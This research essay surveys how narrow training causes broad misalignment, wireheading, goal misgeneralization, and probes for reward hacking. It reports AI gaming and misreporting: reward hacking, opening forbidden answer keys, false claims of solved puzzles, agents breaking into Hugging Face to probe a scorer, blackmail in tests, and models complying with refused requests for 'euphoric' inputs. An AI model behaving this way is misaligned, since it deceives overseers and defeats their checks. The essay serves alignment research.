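*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that even a single rank-1 adapter can produce the effect. Such an adapter changes one weight matrix by b aᵀ, where a and b are vectors, so for any input x it adds

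$$(b\,a^{\top})\,x = (a \cdot x)\, b$$

The size of the push depends on the input, but its direction is always b. A push along one direction is therefore enough to cause broad misbehaviour. But later layers can turn that push into many different effects, so b need not represent "bad".

### Valence, character or meaning

Researchers still dispute why the training spreads so far. A good-or-bad direction would explain it if insecure code, lies and dangerous advice all fall towards the bad end and training moves the model that way. Another explanation is that the model treats the training data as evidence about the character it is playing. A helpful programmer wouldn't secretly sabotage a user's code, so the model shifts towards a character who would, and who also misbehaves in other ways. A third possibility is that the behaviours overlap in meaning. Insecure code and bad financial advice both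 harm someone who asked for help, so a model that learns one has partly learned the other, much as Brown and Young's agents came to assign value to red rings after training on a red cross.

All three explanations can account for the insecure code results and for why the security course makes such a difference, but they predict different changes in other behaviours. If training moves the model along a good-or-bad direction, every kind of bad behaviour should become more common. If the model takes on a new character, only the vices that suit that character should appear. If training spreads through shared meaning, it should mostly affect behaviours close to the training data.

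The most direct evidence favours the explanation that narrow training changes the model's character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* examined a small set of persona-related directions that were present in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before the harmful fine-tuning. Removing activity along these directions throughout the fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding activity along them to the original model produced misalignment that increased with the amount added, up to 45.4 percent. Removing the same directions from the weight updates left the rate at 26.6 percent. This last result counts against the idea that misalignment spreads because updates for the narrow task happen to fall on directions that also govern other behaviour, since blocking those updates should then have lowered the rate substantially.

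These effects are large, and removing the directions worked, unlike removing Gemma's preference vector. But directions that separate kind characters from malicious ones could easily include a good-or-bad direction. Removing only the good-or-bad part in one run and only the rest in another would show which part the misalignment depends on.

Earlier work on personas, which Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI review, has the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues found directions for toxic characters, and steering a model along them increased misbehaviour across many tasks. Dupré la Tour found that training on bad advice suppresses features related to explaining and advising, and that reactivating them realigns the model. The second result is harder to describe as movement towards "bad", because explaining things is more a habit of the assistant character than a virtue.

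Several results count against a single bad direction. If there were only one, models fine-tuned on different data should differ mainly in how badly they behave, not in what they do wrong. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports earlier observations that such models do differ in what they do wrong, so it measures eight misaligned behaviours separately instead of combining them into one rate.

The Llama model trained on financial data gives a more quantitative test. Its score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The researchers steered it with an honesty vector taken from the original model, using two methods:

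| | Original model | After risky-finance training | Steered, method 1 | Steered, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on MASK | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |

Steering made the model much more honest than it was before the harmful training, but at least half of the misalignment remained. If dishonesty and the other misbehaviour lay along a single direction, steering that more than restored honesty should also have removed the other misbehaviour. They seem to share a component, but each also has a component of its own.

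Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, strengthened features for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model became far more exploitative and callous, but its cognitive empathy, the ability to tell what others feel, stayed intact. The intact empathy is only limited evidence against a general bad direction, because cognitive empathy is an ability, and a model can become morally worse without becoming less able.

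Misalignment spreads unevenly across questions, which gives some support to the shared-meaning explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how misaligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning from its activations on those questions before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning also shifted activations in similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. A uniform push towards "bad" would explain the similar shifts, but it would explain the uneven misalignment only if some questions made it easier than others for the model to produce a bad answer.

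Traits can also spread in ways that none of these explanations cover. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Gemini that had learned only from example answers written by another model. It was often confused about the date and would commit blackmail in a contrived test. Removing some small sets of prompts from the training data didn't remove these traits, but having a different model write the answers to those prompts did. Confusion about the date is neither good nor bad, so a good-or-bad direction can't have transmitted it. The traits seem to come from the model that wrote the answers, in ways that Engels and Nanda couldn't trace to particular examples.

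### Rewarding good behaviour

Emergent misalignment usually involves training a model to imitate bad examples. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse case by rewarding good behaviour. They wrote synthetic conversations designed to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for people's welfare, in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. A comparison model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computation, but only on standard data.

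The score on new conversations of the same kind rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 rose by 9.1 percentage points. These evaluations covered deception, sycophancy, medical advice and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score). After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

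Another model, trained on trait data about health only, improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Conversely, training on trait data without health or science still improved performance on health evaluations. The topic of the conversations therefore can't explain the spread, but shared meaning at a more abstract level still might. A model that learns not to invent a medical citation has also learned something about not faking a test result. Jagadeesh and colleagues include this possibility in their hypothesis that fairly few underlying traits may govern many kinds of aligned behaviour.

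Their best control kept the same conversations but changed what earned reward. Rewarding the beneficial traits significantly improved seven of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness and instruction-following significantly improved none. If any reward for good answers pushed a model towards "good" in general, the helpfulness reward should have improved the evaluations too. However, the standard data probably contained plenty of reward for helpfulness already, so adding a little more may have had no further effect.

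Scores also rose by 4.7 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. These gains fit a direction shared by honest and correct answers, as in the work of Lu and colleagues, better than they fit a change towards a kinder character. The gains could also have come from the trait conversations teaching the model to reason more carefully.

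The evaluations give only modest support for a single underlying quantity. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was only 0.107, so a model that does well on one may well do badly on another. The evaluations do share some variation, since the main component accounted for 28.2 percent of it, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 percent by chance.

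Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned both the trait model and a model that had received no reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

| Evaluation | No reinforcement learning | Beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
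| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

On HealthBench the two models became worse by nearly the same amount, so both learned to give bad advice, but the bad behaviour spread much less in the trait model. A good-or-bad direction that every bad behaviour activates wouldn't explain this difference. The persona explanation fits better, because a model with a firmly established character could learn one bad habit without changing the rest of its character. Harmful character prompts also had less effect on the trait model, while a prompt describing a helpful medical character improved both models about equally. But the comparison in the table can't show that beneficial traits protected the model, since any long course of reinforcement learning might have done the same.

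The trait model refused more requests, 23.9 percent against 13.2 percent on the alignment evaluations and 2.7 percent against 1.5 percent in everyday conversation. The extra refusals don't account for the gains, because the trait model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases that neither model refused. The results may not hold for every model. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to improve the newer models, which also had less room for improvement.

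### Why a neutral task is a better test

Honest medical advice and insecure code both carry associations that could explain why training on them spreads to other behaviour. The neutral emoji avoid this problem, yet the maze vectors still affected refusals and confidence. Neither a change of character nor a similarity between rulers and refusals readily explains that effect. Shared meaning could still explain it in a weaker sense, since a rewarded step and a correct answer are both successes.

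Those effects came from steering, however, whereas Jiang and colleagues' trained words made a model's code terser without steering. In both studies, the traits that spread were mostly confidence and willingness. Neither study gives much reason to expect that a model rewarded for stepping on rulers would become more honest, or that one rewarded for stepping on card indexes would commit blackmail. A direct test would be to ask maze-trained models the questions used to test for emergent misalignment, with and without a ruler in the prompt. If the ruler changed the answers, general valence would be the most likely explanation.

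### Traits that spread by correlation

A trait can also become more common under reward because it tends to accompany whatever earns the reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tackle the same problem with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be how strongly an answer shows a trait, T the average of s over the model's answers, and ω an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

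$$\Delta T = \underbrace{\text{Cov}(\omega, s)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

Selection means that answers with the trait become more or less likely, and transmission means that the same answer's score on the trait changes.

Suppose a model answers questions that come with a hint, and the hint is right half the time. The model follows the hint in 40 percent of its answers, half of them correct, and a third of its other answers are correct. Overall, 40 percent of answers are correct. Let an update multiply the probability of each correct answer by 1.3 and of each wrong one by 0.8, which keeps the total at 1. The share of answers that follow the hint becomes

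$$0.2 \times 1.3 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.42$$

so following hints has gained two percentage points, although the reward was only for being correct. If hints were right a tenth of the time and two-thirds of the answers given to wrong-hint questions without following the hint were correct, the same update would reduce the share from 40 to 34 percent.

Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a small Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and it was rewarded only for correct answers. After training, they measured how much a wrong hint drew the model towards the suggested answer. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The selection term closely matched the measured change.

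On the test questions, following the hint was always a mistake. The model had evidently learned to follow hints in general. The equation can't explain why, because it is true by definition, whatever causes the probabilities to change. The likely cause is that following a right hint and following a wrong one are much the same behaviour, so the result doesn't require a general sense of good.

The transmission term is more relevant to valence. This term is zero for traits of the text, because a sycophantic answer is equally sycophantic whichever version of the model writes it. It can be nonzero for activity along a good-or-bad axis, since training changed how the maze model represented the same steps. Soubki and colleagues also tracked internal features, but they trained only the layers above the one they measured, so transmission was zero by design. Measuring both terms while a model learns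 to write insecure code would show whether the model writes more of what it already represents as bad or comes to represent insecure code as good.

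## Redirecting goals and wireheading under each view

If researchers could find a model's goal inside the network, they might be able to replace it directly. John Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "just retarget the search". Researchers would first find the model's own concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. They would then find the process the model uses to search for ways to reach a goal, and rewire it to target that concept.

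The plan assumes that the model's concepts resemble human ones closely enough for researchers to recognise the target, and that its search process can accept different goals. Wentworth thinks people have a search process like this, because someone told to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice can work out how to do it. Rewiring would correct a wrong goal instilled by training, but developers would still have to choose the right one. Wentworth doesn't consider the plan safe enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

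Several commenters doubt that trained networks contain such a search process. One cites Stockfish, a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves but owes much of its strength to specialised knowledge about winning. If its goal became having as many pawns as possible, it could still look ahead, but its endgame tables would be useless. Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a rough guide to the length of the route between any two squares. This reply is more convincing for language models, which take on new tasks all the time, than for agents trained to pursue one thing.

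### Why "good" is not a target

The views also differ in what there would be to rewire. Suppose a model assigns values v₁ and v₂ to two options and chooses the first with probability

$$P(1) = \frac{e^{v_1}}{e^{v_1} + e^{v_2}}$$

With values of 1 and 3, it chooses the first option 12 percent of the time. The table shows what happens when a developer changes the values.

| Change | First value | Second value | Chance of choosing the first |
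|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| Add 1 to both | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Double both | 2 | 6 | 2% |
| Set both to zero | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Reverse both signs | −1 | −3 | 88% |
| Add 1 to the first, subtract 1 from the second | 2 | 2 | 50% |

Adding the same amount of "good" to every option changes nothing, because only the difference between the values matters. Someone who could edit only the general direction could make the model more decisive, indifferent or contrary. Reversing the signs makes the model favour whatever it valued least, which may not be what the developer wants. This looks like redirection only because there are two options. If we add a third option with a value of 2, the model chooses it 24 percent of the time both before and after the reversal.

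To redirect the model, the developer has to change the link between a target and its value. Let a be the direction that represents the new target and g the general direction for "good". One possible edit to a weight matrix W is

$$W' = W + \alpha\, g\, a^{\top}$$

Like the rank-1 adapters that can cause emergent misalignment, this edit always pushes in one direction, g, so the model represents more "good" whenever it represents the target. A generic direction would help with retargeting because the same g would work for any target. The developer would still need to find a, and would also need to weaken the old link, because otherwise the model might pursue both targets. This is only a sketch, and a real network might compute value in several places.

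When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices with the preference vector, they chose which task's words to push up and which to push down. A lasting edit would have to make the model do this itself. If the general-preference view is right, such an edit should affect many kinds of choice, though perhaps only for the character the model was playing when the developer tested it.

On the expected-success view, the developer would need to change what counts as success, which for a language model often means changing the prompt. Pushing activity along the value axis would only make the model more confident in its current approach. If each goal instead stays tied to its own target, there may be no shared direction to connect a new target to. Mini and colleagues could steer their maze network to a chosen square by editing where it located the cheese, but this relied on the network already pursuing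 cheese.

### Four steps to wireheading

A general measure of success might help with retargeting, but it also raises the worry that a model could start to pursue a high reading on the measure itself. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The model has an internal measure of success that affects what it does.
2. It can represent this measure, so that a high reading is something it can plan for.
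3. It can change the reading by means other than succeeding.
4. It prefers changing the reading to succeeding.

The first two views directly support step 1, although most of the evidence for it comes from steering. When Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected Gemma's answers, probes for frustration and desperation predicted whether it would break rules, with the odds rising by about 31 percent for each standard deviation on either probe. But steering the model towards desperation did not make it break more rules, and the effect was about the same as steering with a random vector. The steering vectors were small, so this is only weak evidence that the state has no influence.

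Abdullah and colleagues found that part of the activity on the welfare axis lies within what a model can put into words, which gives some support to step 2. But planning around a state takes more than being able to describe it. Step 3 is fairly easy for a language model because it reads its own output. If an experimenter can change activity on the axis by writing "That's right", the model may be able to do the same by writing reassurance in its own output.

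None of the four views implies step 4. A model can use a measure in every decision without trying to raise its reading. Let V be the model's present measure, s_a the outcome of action a, and V_a the measure as it would be after that action. The model could choose actions in either of two ways:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a V(s_a) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a V_a(s_a)$$

Suppose a model can either finish a proof, which scores 3 by its present measure, or alter itself so that everything scores 10. By its present measure, altering itself scores 0, because the proof would remain unfinished. A model that judges options by its present measure will finish the proof, while one that picks whichever option leads to the highest score afterwards will alter itself. The measure affects the behaviour of both, so we can't use evidence of that effect to determine which kind of model we have.

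Turner's argument that reward strengthens the computations that led to it gives some reason to expect the first kind, unless tampering with the measure earned reward during training. But a commenter on Wentworth's proposal asks why training wouldn't give a search process the concept of reward as its target, if the process works well with a fixed target. Wentworth answers that a search process is more useful if the model can also apply it to new subproblems. This explains why the process would stay flexible, but not what its overall goal would be.

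A state can also cause bad behaviour without being the goal of that behaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues point out that steering Claude towards desperation raised its reward hacking rate from 5 to 70 percent without changing its goals. In the relief-button experiment, models steered towards pain chose the harmful option even when it offered no relief.

| View | Steps it supports | What step 4 would require |
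|---|---|---|
| Existing good-or-bad direction | Step 1, with some evidence for steps 2 and 3 | The model comes to want things to seem good, whether or not they are |
| Expected success | Step 1, with some evidence for step 3 | The model plans to raise its estimate instead of its chance of success |
| General preference | A version of step 1, for how much it favours each option | Being in a good state becomes an option that it favours over others |
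| Target-specific goals | None, since there need be no general measure | Training makes a signal into a target, like cheese |

### Inputs that models find irresistible

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) provides some evidence on the later steps. The researchers created inputs called euphorics, which are designed so that models prefer them as strongly as possible. To make a model choose these inputs over other options, they used reinforcement learning to write text and adjusted the pixels of 256×256 images. The images look like noise to people, but models describe them as kittens, smiley faces or a smiling woman holding a laughing baby.

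The training signal was only which of two options a model preferred, but the euphorics also improved models' reports of their own wellbeing and the tone of their replies. Gioino (2026) reports in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that a euphoric image also made a model less likely to end the conversation. This suggests that preference and apparent mood share a component, as we would expect under the first and third views. The change in tone is weaker evidence than the willingness to continue, because any model that sees kittens and babies in an image may write more cheerfully.

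The Center for AI Safety reports that models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life in contrived settings, and that they preferred descriptions of mundane situations, such as a cosy afternoon, to curing cancer. These preferences are alarming, but they don't amount to wireheading. One of the texts describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. A model that chooses it may favour that scene without considering its own internal state.

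The optimization may also have exploited errors in how models evaluate text. If a model overrates certain combinations of words, a process that searches for highly rated text will find them. Such a text can rank above a human life in a comparison even if the model answers almost every ordinary question sensibly. The researchers, rather than the model, would then have found a way to change the measure without the success it is meant to track.

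Gioino describes two results that come closer to step 4. When models could choose repeatedly among several options, one of which delivered a euphoric, they came to pick that option most of the time. Models that had received euphorics were also more willing, if promised more of them, to comply with requests they would normally refuse.

The repeated choices are partly expected, since the researchers designed the euphorics to win comparisons. The second result is more interesting because the model seems to give something up in exchange for more exposure. But positive steering also makes models more compliant, so the euphorics might weaken refusals even without a promise of more exposure. The result supports step 4 only if that promise weakens refusals more than the exposure alone does.

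A stronger test would let the model choose whether to give up a task it was succeeding at. One option would let it finish a proof, and the other would deliver the euphoric but prevent it from finishing. The prompt would identify the euphoric by a meaningless label so that the model couldn't choose it for its pleasant description. If the model learned to abandon proofs for the label, that would be much better evidence that it preferred changing its internal state to succeeding. Berg and Kaiser's finding that OLMo used a tool to remove negative steering suggests that a model will sometimes act on its own internal state, but it doesn't show that the model would sacrifice a task to do so.

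Richard Ren, one of the researchers, acknowledges to Gioino that whether models are conscious is unsolved. The philosopher Jeff Sebo adds that apparent feelings may belong to a character the model is playing. The preferences that the euphorics act on may also belong to that character. To test this, researchers could optimize a euphoric for the default assistant and try it on the same model playing a contrarian. If it worked equally well, it would probably be acting on something the characters share.

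### Letting a model set its own reward

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, choose the rewards for its own training. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, such as questions about its welfare or about AI risk. After each answer, it chose a reward from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria, and the training algorithm used that number. In half of the 60 runs, the request for a reward told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, the request only asked what reward the model would give its answer.

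The runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced very different models. Some claimed human-like feelings, and others expressed bliss, love for the universe or loyalty to the Party. One produced hyphenated word salad. Another learned to include a grade in its answers, calling them "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10".

This apparent wireheading could have happened without the model wanting high rewards. The training algorithm made highly rated answers more common and rewarded the rating itself only for being a valid number. If praising an answer within the text tends to raise the rating that follows, training will favour self-praise whatever the model's goals are. The experiment therefore illustrates step 3 better than step 4.

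The algorithm, like the one in the maze study, compares each answer with its group's average, which may help explain why the runs diverged. Suppose 15 of the 16 answers to a prompt get an 8 and one gets a 9. The average is 8.0625, so before any rescaling the advantages are

$$9 - 8.0625 = 0.9375, \qquad 8 - 8.0625 = -0.0625$$

Training then strengthens whatever was unusual about the answer that got a 9, even if the difference in quality was trivial. Small accidents early in training could lead to very different characters.

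We might have expected more of the runs to converge if the ratings came from a stable, general sense of good, but this experiment is weak evidence. The model has only two billion parameters, and Zhong describes the work as a toy project in which most design choices were not tested separately. Before training, Qwen gave a single number in 71 of 248 responses, and 42 of those numbers were nines, so its ratings were already high. Many trained models also answered "yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims to have feelings hard to interpret. The ratings a model writes may also have little to do with activity on any internal axis.

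### Seeking a score or seeking a state

"Wireheading" can mean acting on an external reward signal or acting on an internal measure of success, and claims about each need different evidence. A student may want a high mark without caring how it makes her feel, while another who wants to feel successful may avoid difficult courses. Similarly, a model can pursue an external score without pursuing any internal state, and the target-specific view is as compatible with this as the other views are.

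In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for score-seeking by using synthetic documents to teach a model what its grader likes and what another authority, such as users or the law, likes. They did this with copies of the model from different stages of reinforcement learning to see whether further training changed whom the model tried to please. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and the shift toward the grader did not replicate. Reinforcement learning may make some models care more about their graders, but evidently not all of them. Neither result shows whether a model cares about its internal state.

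In a more dramatic example of interest in scores, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part and that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing answer keys. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They could already produce the required answers by other means, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

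The agents were clearly trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended, but it is much less clear that they wanted to be in a particular internal state. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gain information for the group, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score or its own sense of success. METR studied the agents' messages and written reasoning, so its findings can't establish what was happening in their activations.

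Researchers could separate the two motives by letting an agent choose between receiving a passing score but later reading that it had failed, and failing but later reading that it had passed. An agent that wants the score should choose the first, and one that wants to feel successful should choose the second. The agent would have to understand the choice in advance, then forget it for the false report to work. One way to make it forget would be to start a new conversation containing only the report.

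### Making failure feel like success

Developers could cause a form of wireheading by trying to make a model happier. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that developers should keep a model's functional welfare within a safe range, because a model that is doing badly may cheat or give up. But if the axis for functional welfare also tracks success, raising it could teach the model to represent failure as success. They warn that interventions must not damage a model's ability to represent how well it is doing.

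Suppose activity on the axis is +2 when an answer is right and −2 when it is wrong, and the model rechecks its work whenever activity is below 0. Steering that adds 3 changes these values to +5 and +1. The model then never rechecks its work, but the values for right and wrong answers still differ by 4, so later layers could still distinguish them. Training that raises activity on wrong answers to +2 is more damaging, because the axis then carries no information about whether an answer is right.

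Jhaveri and colleagues tested several kinds of training on Gemma 3 27B. One set of models learned from Gemma's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, narrated in a calm or neutral tone. Some of these models also saw 1,500 examples of finding and fixing a planted error. Another model learned to play a joyful character, and another read synthetic documents that presented failure more positively. All the models then continued the same conversations, in which a user had rejected seven of the original model's answers. The original model broke rules in 64.7 percent of them, for example by opening a forbidden answer key or claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle.

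The table shows changes from the original model. Rule-breaking and error repair are in percentage points, and frustration is on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Training | Frustration | Rule-breaking | Errors repaired in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions with error-fixing | −1.47 | −18.5 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions with error-fixing | −0.68 | −16.3 | About the same |
| Calm solutions only | −0.77 | −11.7 | −3.2 to −2.0 |
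| Joyful character | −2.02 | −29.2 | −5.2 |
| Documents about failure | −1.19 | −39.1 | −22.7 |

The joyful character and the documents reduced rule-breaking the most, but they also impaired error correction the most. Most of the fall in rule-breaking had little to do with rejection, because the trained models also broke fewer rules after neutral conversations. Only the joyful character and the documents clearly reduced the extra rule-breaking that rejection causes, by 12.5 and 18.7 points respectively. A model's response to failure and its ability to correct errors may therefore depend on some of the same mechanisms.

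The joyful character fits the warning fairly well, since it caught only 24.5 percent of planted errors, compared with 40.5 percent for the original model. The model trained on the documents also repaired fewer errors than the original, but it flagged 21 percent of correct solutions as needing a fix, compared with 10 percent for the original. If it had simply learned to register failure as success, it should have flagged fewer. Its judgement seems to have become worse on both correct and incorrect solutions. Each of these two results comes from a single training run, so the difference between them could be chance.

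Training on calm solutions together with examples of error-fixing might avoid the conflict. It lowered frustration and rule-breaking while making the model slightly better at repairing errors. The error-fixing examples seem to matter for repair, since training on calm solutions alone made the model slightly worse at this. But the combined training did not clearly reduce the extra rule-breaking caused by rejection, so it may have made the model better behaved in general without changing how it responds to failure.

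According to the abstract of *AI Wellbeing*, euphorics improve functional wellbeing without hurting capabilities. This is encouraging, but a model can do well on a benchmark while becoming worse at noticing its mistakes. In the Gemma experiments, training on narrated solutions did not change accuracy on math problems, but the version without error-fixing examples became worse at repairing errors. Tests of euphorics should therefore include planted errors and impossible tasks as well as ordinary questions.

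Whether the conflict is avoidable depends partly on which view is right. If the axis is only an estimate of success, raising it without making the model more successful must make the estimate less accurate. If the model represents liking and expected success separately, as the boundary and value axes of Jiang and colleagues suggest, developers might be able to raise liking without changing expected success. They could check this by testing whether, after training, the value axis still separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

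## Detecting a goal that training instilled by mistake

Developers have to find a mistaken goal before they can correct it, but a model can earn full reward in training while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent in a new situation still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its developers intended. This can happen even when the reward is correct, unlike reward hacking, in which the reward is faulty and the agent keeps scoring well.

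### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent starts each level on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right end.

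In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repeat of the experiment, the agent collected 59.13 percent of the randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.50 percent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding lava and monsters. Without the baseline, the average could easily hide the problem by suggesting partial success.

Behaviour in training can't reveal the error, however much of it we observe. Langosco and colleagues treat working out an agent's goal as Bayesian inference. For two candidate goals and a recorded episode τ, this gives

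$$\frac{P(\text{end} \mid \tau)}{P(\text{coin} \mid \tau)} = \frac{p(\tau \mid \text{end})}{p(\tau \mid \text{coin})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{end})}{P(\text{coin})}$$

When the coin is at the end, a coin-seeking agent and an end-seeking agent behave identically. The first ratio on the right is then 1, so even a million perfect episodes would not change the odds. Suppose instead that the coin is in the middle and the agent runs past it. If a coin-seeking agent would do this 5 percent of the time and an end-seeking agent 60 percent, the ratio is 12, so a single episode turns even odds into 12 to 1 in favor of end-seeking.

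Varying the training levels helps for the same reason. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2 percent of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. But developers have to suspect that position matters before they vary it, and a language model's training data contains too many coinciding features to separate them all.

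### What a general score could reveal

If a model represents everything it favours along one direction, an auditor could use that direction to search for mistaken goals. The auditor would describe thousands of outcomes to the model, measure activity along the direction for each, and look for unexpected ones among those that score highest. The model wouldn't have to take any action or answer honestly, and the auditor wouldn't need a theory about the goal in advance. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey got a surprise of this kind when they found higher activity along their value axis on prompts that mentioned an evaluator.

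However, a high score only shows that the model favours something about an outcome, not which feature of it. Suppose that an agent's score for a scene is

$$v = a \cdot (\text{coin}) + b \cdot (\text{end})$$

where each feature is 1 if the agent has reached it and 0 otherwise. The table compares three agents.

| Scene | Wants the coin (a = 4, b = 0) | Wants the end (a = 0, b = 4) | Wants both (a = 2, b = 2) |
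|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin in the middle | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| End without a coin | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the scene from training, the score is just the sum of a and b, which is the same for all three agents. The agents' scores differ in the other scenes, including those of the mixed case, which resembles the maze network drawn to both cheese and the corner. But an auditor would build those scenes only after thinking of the end as a possible goal. Similarly, for a coding assistant, "the tests pass" and "the program works" usually coincide. To find out which the model favours, the auditor would have to score a broken program that passes its tests and a working program that fails a faulty test.

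Langosco and colleagues ran a test like this on the CoinRun agent's critic, comparing its estimates of future reward at different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Researchers can therefore detect a mistaken goal from a single general estimate of value if they vary the right features.

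The critic's estimate would also have led to a slightly wrong diagnosis. The actor, which chooses the moves, had learned to go right. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, which suggests that the goal was to reach the wall. A general valence direction in a language model could mislead an auditor in the same way if it doesn't control the model's choices, and removing the preference vector from Gemma barely changed Gemma's choices.

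### Probes for reward hacking

Other researchers look for signs of one known kind of misbehaviour instead of a general score. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire tested three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of attempts, depending on the model and test. Goodfire seems to define reward hacking broadly, since its examples include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests as well as copying a solution from memory.

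Goodfire found a direction associated with this behaviour by taking a difference in means from simple, made-up code examples. To learn what the direction represents, it looked for the internet text that activated it most. One passage is about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes an image-processing system that cheated by using a nearly imperceptible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither is a coding task, so the direction isn't limited to the kind of example that produced it.

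Both passages are about gaming a measure, which suggests that the direction represents something narrower than wrongdoing in general. But a direction for wrongdoing might also respond most strongly to the kind of wrongdoing in the original examples. A better test would include cruelty or theft that involves no gaming, and gaming that nobody would object to, such as exploiting a test because its owner asked for a demonstration. A direction for gaming should respond only to the requested exploit, while a direction for wrongdoing should respond only to the cruelty or theft.

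According to Goodfire, its probes catch cases that monitors reading a model's written reasoning miss, and they generalize well beyond their training data. When monitoring many transcripts, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If nearly all were honest, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would wrongly flag about 481,000.

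In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. They labelled an attempt as a shortcut if the final files showed, for example, altered tests or hard-coded answers. Their monitor combines simple features of the finished files with the model's activations as it writes. They measured detection on 40,552 of the attempts, from problems they had kept out of training, and the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.997 for telling shortcuts from honest attempts at the same problem.

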